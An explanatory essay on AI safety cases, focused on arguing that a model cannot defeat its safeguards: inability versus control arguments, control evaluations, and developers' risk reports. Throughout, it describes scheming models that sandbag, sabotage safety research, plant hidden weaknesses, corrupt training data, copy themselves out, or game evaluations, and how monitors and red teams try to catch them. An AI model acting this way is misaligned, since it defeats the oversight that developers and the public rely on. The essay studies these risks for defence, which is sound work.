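# Claiming That an AI Model Cannot Defeat Its Safeguards

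## What a safety case is and what it means to claim inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun writing them too. The simplest argument an AI developer can make in a safety case is inability, the claim that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm in question, whatever it or its users tried to do.

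A broad inability claim is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, and a narrow one is only that it could not do so while named safeguards are in force. Developers relied on the broad claim while their models were weak. Once a model can do much of a developer's own research and engineering, the broad claim becomes hard to defend, and the developer has to rely on the narrow one.

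### Origins in hazardous industries

Safety cases developed in Britain, largely in response to accidents. *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, in Nuclear Engineering International, traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compares their use in six industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways.

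In these industries, regulators used to write technical rules, and companies showed that they had followed them. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the company must show in its own way that it has met that goal. The organisation responsible for a nuclear site, for example, writes and owns the site's safety case, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), a notice from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Setting goals instead of rules suits technologies that change faster than rulebooks do.

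AI developers borrowed the idea around 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote versions of it into their safety policies, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, started a research programme on it. AISI's researchers did not think anyone could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available at the time. They proposed safety case sketches, which outline such an argument for a hypothetical system to find out what a developer would have to show. Much of the published work on the narrow inability claim takes this form.

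### The four parts, and who bears the burden of proof

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrates each part with an imaginary AI model.

The scope is the conditions under which the case holds: which model, who can use it, which safeguards are running, and for how long. In the illustration, anyone with a free online account can use the model, while an AI assistant watches for violations of the usage policy and reports them to staff. The scope also allows for some improvement after release, including a year's worth of better prompting and supporting software. Once the model has improved by that much, the developer must write a new case.

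The objectives define "safe enough". There is no settled standard for this, so the term can stand for very different levels of risk in different safety cases. Buhl and colleagues choose a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. For a catastrophe of roughly that size, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give the example of a 0.1% probability over the whole period of use. For a model used for one year, that threshold is ten thousand times more permissive.

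Evidence, the familiar part of a safety case, includes test results, expert judgement and records of how the company works. The arguments connect the evidence to the objectives by breaking the large claim into smaller ones and explaining why the smaller ones, if true, establish the large one. They are the part most easily left out. A developer who publishes only forty pages of test scores has provided evidence but has not explained why those scores imply that the risk is low.

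Buhl and colleagues also state the central rule, that a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A British military crash shows what can happen when people writing a safety case assume safety from the start. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all fourteen people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but its authors had declared the aircraft safe without properly treating 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech by the judge who had led the inquiry. The speech includes "prior assumptions of safety" among the failings. The British nuclear regulator adopted this lesson, and its current guide for inspectors, ONR's *Safety cases*, lists an underlying assumption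 of safety among the symptoms of a poor case.

Even a well-made safety case does not guarantee much. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases reduce harm, although most practitioners think they do. A safety case does reliably allow critics to examine the reasoning behind a safety claim.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that an AI developer could make into four kinds. In their analogy, the AI system is a robber and the catastrophe is the theft of a diamond. Each kind of argument gives a different reason why the robber will not steal the diamond.

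| Kind of argument | The robber | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant who cannot walk. | The model is too weak to help develop a biological weapon, even with no restrictions on its use. |
| Control | The robber is in jail. | The model could develop such a weapon if it had free use of the internet, but monitoring systems prevent it. |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal. | The model could cause the harm, but it reliably follows its developer's rules. |
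| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for the diamond. | An AI adviser whose judgement is at least as good as a human expert's reports that the model is safe. |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this table as models improved. An inability argument works only while the model is weak, and they thought that any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Arguing trustworthiness or deference for an advanced system would probably require research advances that nobody had yet made. Control is the argument for the period in between, when a model is strong enough to be dangerous and nobody can yet prove that it is trustworthy.

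### Control as inability with the safeguards counted in

Clymer and colleagues build the inability and control arguments from the same parts, and most of what follows about the narrow inability claim depends on this.

An argument from inability starts with a red team, meaning people or AI systems assigned to play the adversary, who list the ways the model or its users might cause the harm. Nobody can safely test whether a model will develop a weapon, so the red team designs harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies either. The developer then trains the model on these tasks to bring out whatever ability it has, and finds that it still fails. The developer must also defend three claims: that this training brings out the model's ability, that the model will remain incapable while it is in use, and that the red team is about as good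 at finding strategies as the model and its users would be.

For a control argument, the developer repeats the same steps with the control measures switched on. Control measures are safeguards, such as monitoring, access restrictions and human review, that are meant to work even if the model is hostile. The red team looks for strategies that would cause the harm despite these measures, and the developer has to show that the model cannot carry out those strategies. Clymer and colleagues describe this as "applying the same structure of argument from inability". The claim is still about what the model cannot do, but a developer who has conceded that the model knows enough to do damage must now show that it cannot get past the safeguards to do it.

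Later work has made a similar distinction. In one attempt to reclassify the arguments, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts control arguments and arguments from a model's intrinsic limits in a single "capability-oriented" family.

Refusal training is also described there as an intrinsic limit, which is a mistake by Clymer and colleagues' definitions. A model that refuses a request can usually still carry it out, so refusals are evidence of trustworthiness, not inability. Anyone judging a claim that a model "cannot" do something should check whether the evidence supports inability or only trustworthiness.

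A broad inability claim means that a model would be harmless anywhere. A control argument, such as the claim that a model cannot defeat its safeguards, applies only where those safeguards are in place, so it brings extra obligations. The developer has to keep thieves from getting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because they could run it with no safeguards at all. The developer also has to show that the safeguards can be relied on. Clymer and colleagues describe a setup in which one AI model monitors another, and they point out that the developer must justify relying on the monitor with a trustworthiness argument. So a case that appears to rest only on control may also depend on a claim that the AI monitor will behave well.

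Both arguments share a weakness, because both require the developer to prove an absence. A single success shows that a model can do a dangerous task, but a hundred failures don't show that it can't. The testers may have prompted it badly, or it may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Feakins and colleagues raise a related objection from safety engineering. They argue that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and not merely because it did not crash in tests, whereas AI developers tend to call a finished system safe because they could find nothing wrong with it. The objection seems strongest against the broad inability claim, which rests almost entirely on failed attempts. It seems weaker against control measures, because people designed them and a developer can explain why they should work as well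 as report that they did.

### Treating a model as hostile without believing that it is

The narrow inability claim matters most for internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that developed it, including before or without public release. Some authors reserve the term for models that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sensibly rejects that restriction because a publicly sold model may also do safety-critical work inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists what sets internal use apart: the model may run in a different configuration from the public version, with privileged access and on high-stakes work, and outsiders see very little of it. Outsiders may therefore have to rely mostly on a written safety case.

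In a control argument, the model doing this work is untrusted, meaning it is treated as possibly hostile, whatever its real aims. Clymer and colleagues assume that such a model, and any untrusted user, will pursue the best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. They do not assume this of every part of the system. In their example, they treat the working model and its user as untrusted but the monitor as reliable.

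Assuming that an AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims are not the ones its developer intended, need not be an accusation. A bank can require two people to open the vault without concluding that either is a thief. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the premise as a "conservative assumption" and endorses it on those terms.

There are good reasons to assume that a model will try to subvert its safeguards. AISI found researchers widely divided on whether capable models would do this, among other questions, and a developer who assumes they would does not have to wait for researchers to agree. Testing may not settle the question either. Buhl and colleagues warn that AI systems may change their behaviour strategically to pass evaluations, in which case a hostile model and a well-meaning one could produce the same results. Safeguards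 that hold against a model doing its best to get past them should also hold against one that makes the same attempt half-heartedly or by accident.

Under this assumption, the developer can no longer use the model's good conduct as evidence in a control argument. Months of helpful, honest work may be a fair reason to think a model is likely to be trustworthy, but a patient adversary would have behaved the same way.

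## Check whether the broad claim still holds

The broad claim is worth checking first because, unlike the narrow one, it doesn't require the developer to defend its monitoring or security. The developer has to check it separately for each kind of harm, because a model that is very bad at designing pathogens may still be capable enough to tamper with the code that trains its successor.

### How developers support the claim

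Developers usually support the broad claim with a threshold and a set of tests. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which experts set red lines, the levels of ability a model would need to do serious harm. The developer then has to justify where those lines are and present test results showing that its model has crossed none of them.

Suppose the worry is that a model could survive on the internet by itself, earning money and copying itself until it had substantial resources. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether it can open an account on a website for paid piecework, as a proxy task. A model that cannot do that is very unlikely to be able to do the rest.

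A model's failure on a test is not enough to support the broad claim, because the test measures the model at one time, with one set of prompts and tools. After release, users find better prompts and write better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and retry. The developer's testers are unlikely to have found the best of either. So the developer has to show a margin of safety, meaning that the model falls well short of the dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues propose testing the model on progressively harder versions of the same task. If it can manage only the easier versions, the gap between those and the real attack is the margin. Buhl and colleagues also allow for further training after the tests, using more than a tenth as much computation as the original run.

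Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument "strong" for practicality and for the confidence it can give, but "weak" for scalability, meaning how capable a system it can cover. For even a "moderate" rating, the argument would have to cover systems that automate half of all cognitive work. Such a system could probably also keep itself running at a profit on the internet, which is one of the abilities the tests are meant to rule out. Useful and dangerous abilities largely come together, so a developer that kept its models weak to keep the broad claim true would have little to sell.

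The claim can also fail when a model passes nearly all the tests, because they no longer show how far it is from danger. This had happened by February 2026, when Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The model had saturated Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* by METR, an independent group that tests advanced AI models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

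METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. When judging other broad claims, it likewise helps to consider separately whether the claim is true and whether the developer has shown that it is.

### Why automated research defeats it inside the company

To sabotage an AI company's research, an employee would need to understand the code, change it without breaking it, run experiments, and have access to the systems involved. A model that does the company's research has these skills and this access because the job requires them. Its work already includes altering training runs, so evaluators don't need a proxy task to find out whether it can.

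Anthropic conceded most of this in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company was using heavily for its own coding and research. The assessment covers six pathways to serious harm:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- undermining particular pieces of safety research
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code that would help later, misaligned models
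- corrupting the training data of future models
- copying itself out of the company and operating independently
- running inside the company without authorisation over a long period

The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to do most of what these pathways involve. Anthropic concluded that "we cannot rely solely on limited affordances to rule out any of the pathways", where affordances are the actions a model's access allows it to take.

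The company still rated the overall risk "very low", though higher than for earlier models. It based that rating on estimates of how likely the model was to attempt one of these actions and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Neither estimate implies that the model would be harmless in every setting.

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, a developer's case against the risk of sabotage may depend heavily on the limits of the model's abilities while sabotage is "merely plausible". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to also draw on internal restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence about the model's inclinations.

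A model that is good at research may still be bad at sabotage. Most sabotage would have to go unnoticed to do lasting damage, and a brilliant engineer may be bad at deception. This is a reasonable objection, and Anthropic uses a similar argument when it says its models probably lack strong covert capabilities. But it doesn't support the broad claim, because a saboteur has to hide only if someone is looking. The claim that the model would be caught is a narrow one, since it depends on the people and systems that would catch it.

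### How much of the research AI does

The argument so far depends on models doing a large part of a developer's research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on a workshop it held in July 2025, describes disagreement about whether they do. Some observers saw AI companies' growing use of AI as a sign that full automation was on the way, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

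The mundane reading has since become harder to maintain, at least for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of its code contributions in September. The company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

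Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as they did before 2025, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The volume of code still matters for a sabotage argument, because someone else has to check each line that a model writes, whether or not it made the company more productive.

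The 26% figure is more relevant, because leading a piece of work involves choosing what to do as well as typing it. It is also less reliable, because Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, which is a problem in a case that treats the model as possibly hostile. A hostile model would probably have more reason to understate its role than to exaggerate it, so the figure may still be useful as a rough minimum.

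### Thresholds for automated research

Developers set separate thresholds for the point at which AI might speed up AI research itself. Under version 3.4 of its policy, effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating the research.

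Under Anthropic's definition of the acceleration, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

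Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so at double the rate it would grow about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

This is a much higher threshold than doubling each researcher's output. Suppose a project has five weeks of coding and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project still takes more than five and a half weeks, so its pace has not quite doubled. Kwa (2026) calculates that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies its researchers' output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal view, which some colleagues dispute. Even if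 the calculation is right, the pace of progress may have risen by much less.

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to mid-July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The blogger thezvi goes through the company's reasons in *Anthropic Risk Report*. For the substitution test, Anthropic measured how often a model could find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic estimated that a full substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. The company had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, so these scores understate how much of the everyday work the models could handle.

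For the acceleration test, Anthropic tracked a combined index of its models' abilities over time. Its Opus models were on the existing trend line and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it, but Anthropic did not believe that AI assistance had caused the jump. AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, Webull reported. Anthropic was less confident in this view than before, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. It also regarded a doubling of research speed as only an early warning. According to thezvi, it was most concerned that effective scale could grow by between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

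The reason about the cause of the jump is the weakest. A company can measure an index, but it has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI, and that estimate gets harder as fewer people work without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive non-public data, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

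Five days after that review appeared, Anthropic changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The words "observe or expect" in the policy allow for this.

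OpenAI set its thresholds differently in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reached the "High" level if it helped OpenAI's researchers, relative to 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's lower level thus measures help to individual researchers, which Anthropic explicitly chooses not to use as its measure. Its upper level corresponds to a fivefold speed-up, compared with a doubling for Anthropic's. A statement that a model is "below the threshold for automated research" therefore means little unless the developer specifies the threshold.

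Such a statement also doesn't show that the model is incapable of sabotage. These thresholds mostly concern how fast a whole company moves, but one capable model with access to one important system could be enough for sabotage. Anthropic stopped relying on limited access in April, seven months before it decided it had met its research threshold.

### Harms for which the claim may survive

The broad claim is more likely to hold where the harm requires something that office work at an AI company does not supply. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of weapon. For this harm, too, Anthropic relies on safeguards. It already has classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, among other measures, and plans to maintain or improve them.

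The higher threshold is for new kinds of weapon. A model meets it if it could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for everything from designing the agent to spreading it. A developer may still be able to argue that its model cannot do this, and the tests are better suited to this question. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a task. But the claim would need a wide margin, because a model's knowledge of biology can improve without anyone intending it.

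Automated research in fields that depend on physical work is another candidate. For its August report, Anthropic asked people in several fields how much AI was speeding up their work. One person in robotics estimated 10%, and those in biotechnology saw little effect yet on development times, because AI doesn't shorten the laboratory work. These are a few people's impressions, and thezvi suspects that the biotechnologists underestimate what is coming. Still, better code would not remove the delay from laboratory work.

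Some claims that sound broad are really about access. A developer might write that a model "cannot" leave the company's servers because it has no route to the open internet. If changing a network setting would make the claim false, the claim is narrow, and the developer has to defend the setting.

Even a sound broad claim may stop holding sooner than its author planned. Anthropic warns in its policy that automating AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. If prompting and scaffolding improved at twice the expected rate, the one-year allowance in Buhl and colleagues' illustration would run out in six months.

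## State the narrower claim exactly

Once the broad claim fails for some kind of harm, the developer has to make a claim about its safeguards instead. "The model cannot defeat our safeguards" is too vague to test, so the claim must name the model, the setting, the safeguards, the outcomes to prevent, the period, and the highest probability of those outcomes the developer will tolerate.

### What the claim has to name

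*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* works through an example about RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. The claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. "The agent" means a particular combination of model version, scaffolding and permissions.

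The example has two periods. The agent works for three months, but RobotCorp counts any harm over the whole life of the robots that run its code, because a fault might not injure anyone for years. A claim that gives only one period should specify whether that period covers the model's actions or the resulting harm.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is the weakest part, and RobotCorp's safety case lists the lack of any derivation for it as an open problem. The case divides the limit among three sources of harm, allowing 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice and 1 in 40,000 each for honest mistakes and scheming by the AI, which means covertly pursuing aims that the company did not intend. An argument that covers only scheming therefore has to meet the stricter limit of 1 in 40,000. Because RobotCorp's claim covers only three months, renewing it for a year would mean tolerating a risk of up to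 about 4 in 10,000.

A developer could also set a relative limit. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that internal use should not be meaningfully riskier than AI systems already available to the public. A relative limit is probably easier to argue than an absolute one, but each riskier public model raises the baseline, so the limit can loosen without anyone deciding that it should.

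In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, but the case left key terms unclear. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing it. They reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that they could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The case also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which started at losses above $1 billion or 100 deaths from a single incident.

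The case also relied on human oversight without specifying what it involved. For this reason, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* argues that DeepMind's inability case "was in fact a control case". The distinction matters to customers, who get the model but not DeepMind's oversight. A developer that doesn't list its safeguards can mistake a narrow claim for a broad one.

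### The claim in symbols

Call the model M, the setting E, the safeguards S, the outcomes H, the period T and the limit ε. The narrow claim is then:

For every strategy *a* open to M, P(H during T | M follows *a* in E, with S in force) < ε

The narrower claim is that, with the safeguards in force, the chance that the model causes one of the named outcomes during the period stays below the limit, whatever the model tries.

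The word "every" makes the claim demanding. Suppose a model has 100 possible strategies. The safeguards always stop 99 of them, and the last succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is 0.1%, but a hostile model would not choose its strategy at random, so the figure to compare with the limit is 10%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, includes a similar requirement that a control safety case ensure the safety of all the model's outputs.

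The words "open to M" limit the claim to strategies that the model can carry out. A developer can therefore support the claim by strengthening the safeguards or by showing that the model has few such strategies. Either way, the developer has to state what it assumes the model can do. RobotCorp assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the whole review process, but cannot alter the systems that run the checks.

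A strategy is a plan for the whole period, so it may include several attempts. Clymer and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this when the developer withdraws the model as soon as it catches an attempt. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is:

P(succeeds) / (P(succeeds) + P(caught))

If 1% of attempts succeed, 19% get caught and the other 80% fail unnoticed, a model that keeps trying has a 1/20, or 5%, chance of succeeding before it is caught, five times the success rate of a single attempt. The formula treats attempts as independent, which may be too optimistic because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a model could learn about the safeguards from attempts that nobody noticed.

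### How it relates to the broad claim

The broad claim covers every realistic setting and every set of safeguards, including none. It therefore implies the narrow claim, as long as the outcomes, period and limit are the same. Refuting the narrow claim would then also refute the broad one. The narrow claim does not imply the broad one, because a model might cause the harm half the time without safeguards and almost never with them.

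Developers usually test the broad claim by testing the model without safeguards and assuming that adding some could only reduce the risk. This is normally reasonable, but a safeguard can create a new route to harm, especially if it has privileged access to many machines. The review by Barrett and colleagues cites the July 2024 incident in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

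Because the safeguards are part of the narrow claim, a developer that changes one is making a new claim. If it replaces its monitoring system, tests of the old system don't establish that the new claim is true. The same goes for changes to the model or its permissions. When RobotCorp updates any part of its agent's configuration, the agent may only propose code, not merge it, until the company has validated the new version. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns systems of several AI agents, similarly calls for new certification after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rules.

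Delaney and colleagues are more lenient. They don't think that adding one tool or updating a system prompt requires a new assessment by itself, although they warn that small changes can add up. Strictly, any change results in a new claim, but a company that edits its software every day could never finish validating it. The developer can avoid this problem by describing a safeguard by what it does. For example, the claim can specify that "a person reviews every flagged action before it takes effect" instead of naming "version 4.2 of the review tool", so that it can still apply after a software update. The developer still has to check that the updated tool meets the description.

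Some changes to the claim need no new evidence because they only weaken it. If the claim holds for a year, it also holds for the first six months of that year, and if it holds with a limit of 0.1%, it also holds with a limit of 1%.

### Why the weights must be secure

The narrow claim does not cover a stolen copy of the model, which would run without the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a prerequisite for any control argument. The broad claim does not require secure weights, because it should hold even if the developer publishes them.

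Suppose a developer's safeguards keep the risk of harm from its own copy of the model at 0.1% for the year. If there is also a 1% chance that someone steals the weights, and a 50% chance that a stolen copy causes that harm, theft adds 0.5%, five times the risk from the developer's copy. Better monitoring of the developer's copy would not reduce the risk from theft.

A model's weights can be stolen with or without its help. Whether outsiders can steal them without its help depends on their skill and the company's security, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could test this. A model that copies itself out of the company, or helps a thief, causes one of the outcomes the safeguards are meant to prevent. A developer that treats all theft as its security team's responsibility may never test its safeguards against theft that involves the model.

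The safeguards can be lost even if nobody steals the weights. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that a thief might instead take the key insights needed to reproduce the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds the condition that nobody modifies the model so that it can use its dangerous abilities.

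### Three claims about scheming

Balesni and colleagues break down the risk from scheming into three probabilities:

P(harm from scheming) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes harm, if it schemes)

They propose three main claims that a developer could make, each of which would keep one of these probabilities low.

| Claim | What the developer argues | Probability that is low |
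|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | The model cannot work out a covert plan and carry it out. | It can scheme. |
| Harm inability | The model may be able to scheme, but it could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to prevent one. | It causes harm, if it schemes. |
| Harm control | The model might cause a catastrophe if left alone, but the safeguards would prevent it. | It causes harm, if it schemes. |

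Harm control is the narrow claim applied to scheming, and AISI has since published a safety case sketch based on it. Harm inability is usually the broad claim, but Balesni and colleagues also allow a version limited to one setting. For example, a model with superhuman powers of persuasion could not use them if it only sorted items into categories. That version holds only while the developer keeps the model in that job, so it is closer to the narrow claim than the usual version is.

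Scheming inability supports safety only under certain conditions, though it looks like a broad claim because it concerns only the model's reasoning. Balesni and colleagues find it reassuring because a model that cannot scheme is easy to catch, which helps only if someone is there to catch it. The claim also assumes that the model could not cause the harm without scheming. Barrett and colleagues reject a similar assumption in DeepMind's case. One of their counterexamples is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in August 2012 without anyone hiding anything, after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. A developer could reply that its case covers only scheming, not accidents, but it would then have to state this in the claim.

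Balesni and colleagues test all three claims on a hypothetical AI agent that prepares training data for other models inside an AI company. The scheming inability claim fails because the agent does well on most tests of simple scheming and people do not always see its reasoning. The harm inability claim fails because the agent succeeds in about 50% of simulated attempts to corrupt the data.

The developer can defend only harm control, and only after its first two sets of safeguards have failed. With the third set, automated monitoring misses 1% of attempts and human reviewers miss 0.5% of the rest, so 1.495% go undetected. The agent fails in half of those, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75%. Using Clymer and colleagues' formula to account for repeated attempts barely changes this rate, because the developer nearly always catches the agent on its first attempt.

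These numbers are invented, and the third set includes a monitoring method that nobody had yet validated in the way the example describes. The example still shows how one model can fail the broad claim and pass the narrow one. It is less helpful for setting the limit, because the imaginary judge accepts 0.75%, more than seven times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. Whether 0.75% is also the overall risk from this kind of sabotage depends on how likely the agent is to attempt it.

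### Assuming an attempt or estimating its likelihood

The narrow claim covers what would happen if the model followed a harmful strategy. It leaves out the second of Balesni and colleagues' three probabilities, the chance that a model able to scheme will do so. In effect, the developer sets that chance to 100%.

Suppose a model using its best strategy would have a 2% chance of defeating its safeguards if it tried, counting repeated tries over the whole period. If the developer assumes the model will try, the risk is 2%. If the developer puts the chance that it will try at 5%, the risk is 0.1% (5% × 2%). With a risk limit of 0.5%, the model fails on the first calculation and passes on the second, although its safeguards are the same.

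The second figure may well be closer to the truth, but it rests partly on the developer's view of the model's character. It is therefore no longer purely an inability claim, because it combines a control argument with an argument from trustworthiness. If the developer has misjudged the model and the chance of an attempt is actually 50%, the risk is 1%, and 2% is still a valid upper bound.

Developers do argue from a model's character. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, Anthropic argued in its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview that the company's tests would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in the model.

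Tests of behaviour can easily make an attempt look less likely than it is. Balesni and colleagues' hypothetical agent behaves safely in 99.9% of 1,000 situations designed to tempt it. The remaining 0.1% is a rate per situation, so an agent that misbehaved at that rate would have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 real opportunities. Multiplying the 0.1% by the 0.75% success rate therefore would not give the risk for the year. Balesni and colleagues also consider a model that misbehaves only once in 10,000 opportunities, which would have about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

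Balesni and colleagues therefore use evidence about a model's aims only to support a safety case that rests mainly on other arguments. Delaney and colleagues expect such evidence to matter most in the long run, because they consider safeguards alone a fragile defence against a powerful hostile model. They recommend that developers provide evidence on means, motive and opportunity together.

These positions are compatible if the developer reports the two probabilities separately. The developer can state that an attempt would succeed 2% of the time, then give its 5% estimate and the evidence for it. A reader who doesn't trust the 5% estimate can still use the 2% figure.

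## Set out the argument that supports the claim

Even a precisely worded claim needs an argument that connects it to the evidence. A good example to follow is the safety case sketch that Tomek Korbak and colleagues at AISI and elsewhere published in January 2025. One collaborator, Joshua Clymer, was lead author of the 2024 framework that sorts safety arguments into four kinds.

The sketch is about a hypothetical AI agent that writes software inside an AI company. The agent can run code, use the internet, and access secrets such as the code behind the company's most advanced models. The harm is a leak of those secrets to the public internet. Korbak (2025) states the claim in *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk about the sketch. With the control measures in place, the probability of a leak is claimed to be at most 1%.

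The talk doesn't state what period the 1% covers. If the company accepted that risk every month, the chance of a leak over a year would be about 11%.

### From a test result to a probability

The developer estimates the probability with a control evaluation, in which a red team tries to cause the leak while a blue team runs the safeguards. The red team devises strategies, asks the developers for tasks where a model could attempt them, and builds substitute models that do. The teams then run a proxy deployment, a smaller imitation of the real use. The developer uses the red team's success rate to estimate the risk at full scale.

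The safety case has to show that this estimate is acceptable and that the real risk is no higher. Korbak supports the second point with three further claims, which are roughly as follows:

- The red-team claim: the red team drew out the model's full ability to cause the leak.
- The safeguards claim: the safeguards work at least as well in use as they did in the test.
- The extrapolation claim: the developer was conservative in estimating the risk in use from the results of the test.

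Let *p* be the chance of a leak each time there is an opportunity to cause one. The red-team and safeguards claims together imply:

*p*(model, in use) ≤ *p*(model, in the test) ≤ *p*(red team, in the test)

The extrapolation claim links this rate to a probability for the whole period. In the simplest case, with *n* independent opportunities, that probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose the red team succeeds at 0.01% of opportunities, and the agent will have 50 of them. The estimated risk is about 0.5%, half the limit. If the real model is three times as good at causing leaks as the red team's substitutes, the risk is about 1.5% and the safety case fails. The result is the same if the safeguards miss three times as many attempts in use as they did in testing, or if the agent has 150 opportunities. If all three happen together, the risk is about 13%.

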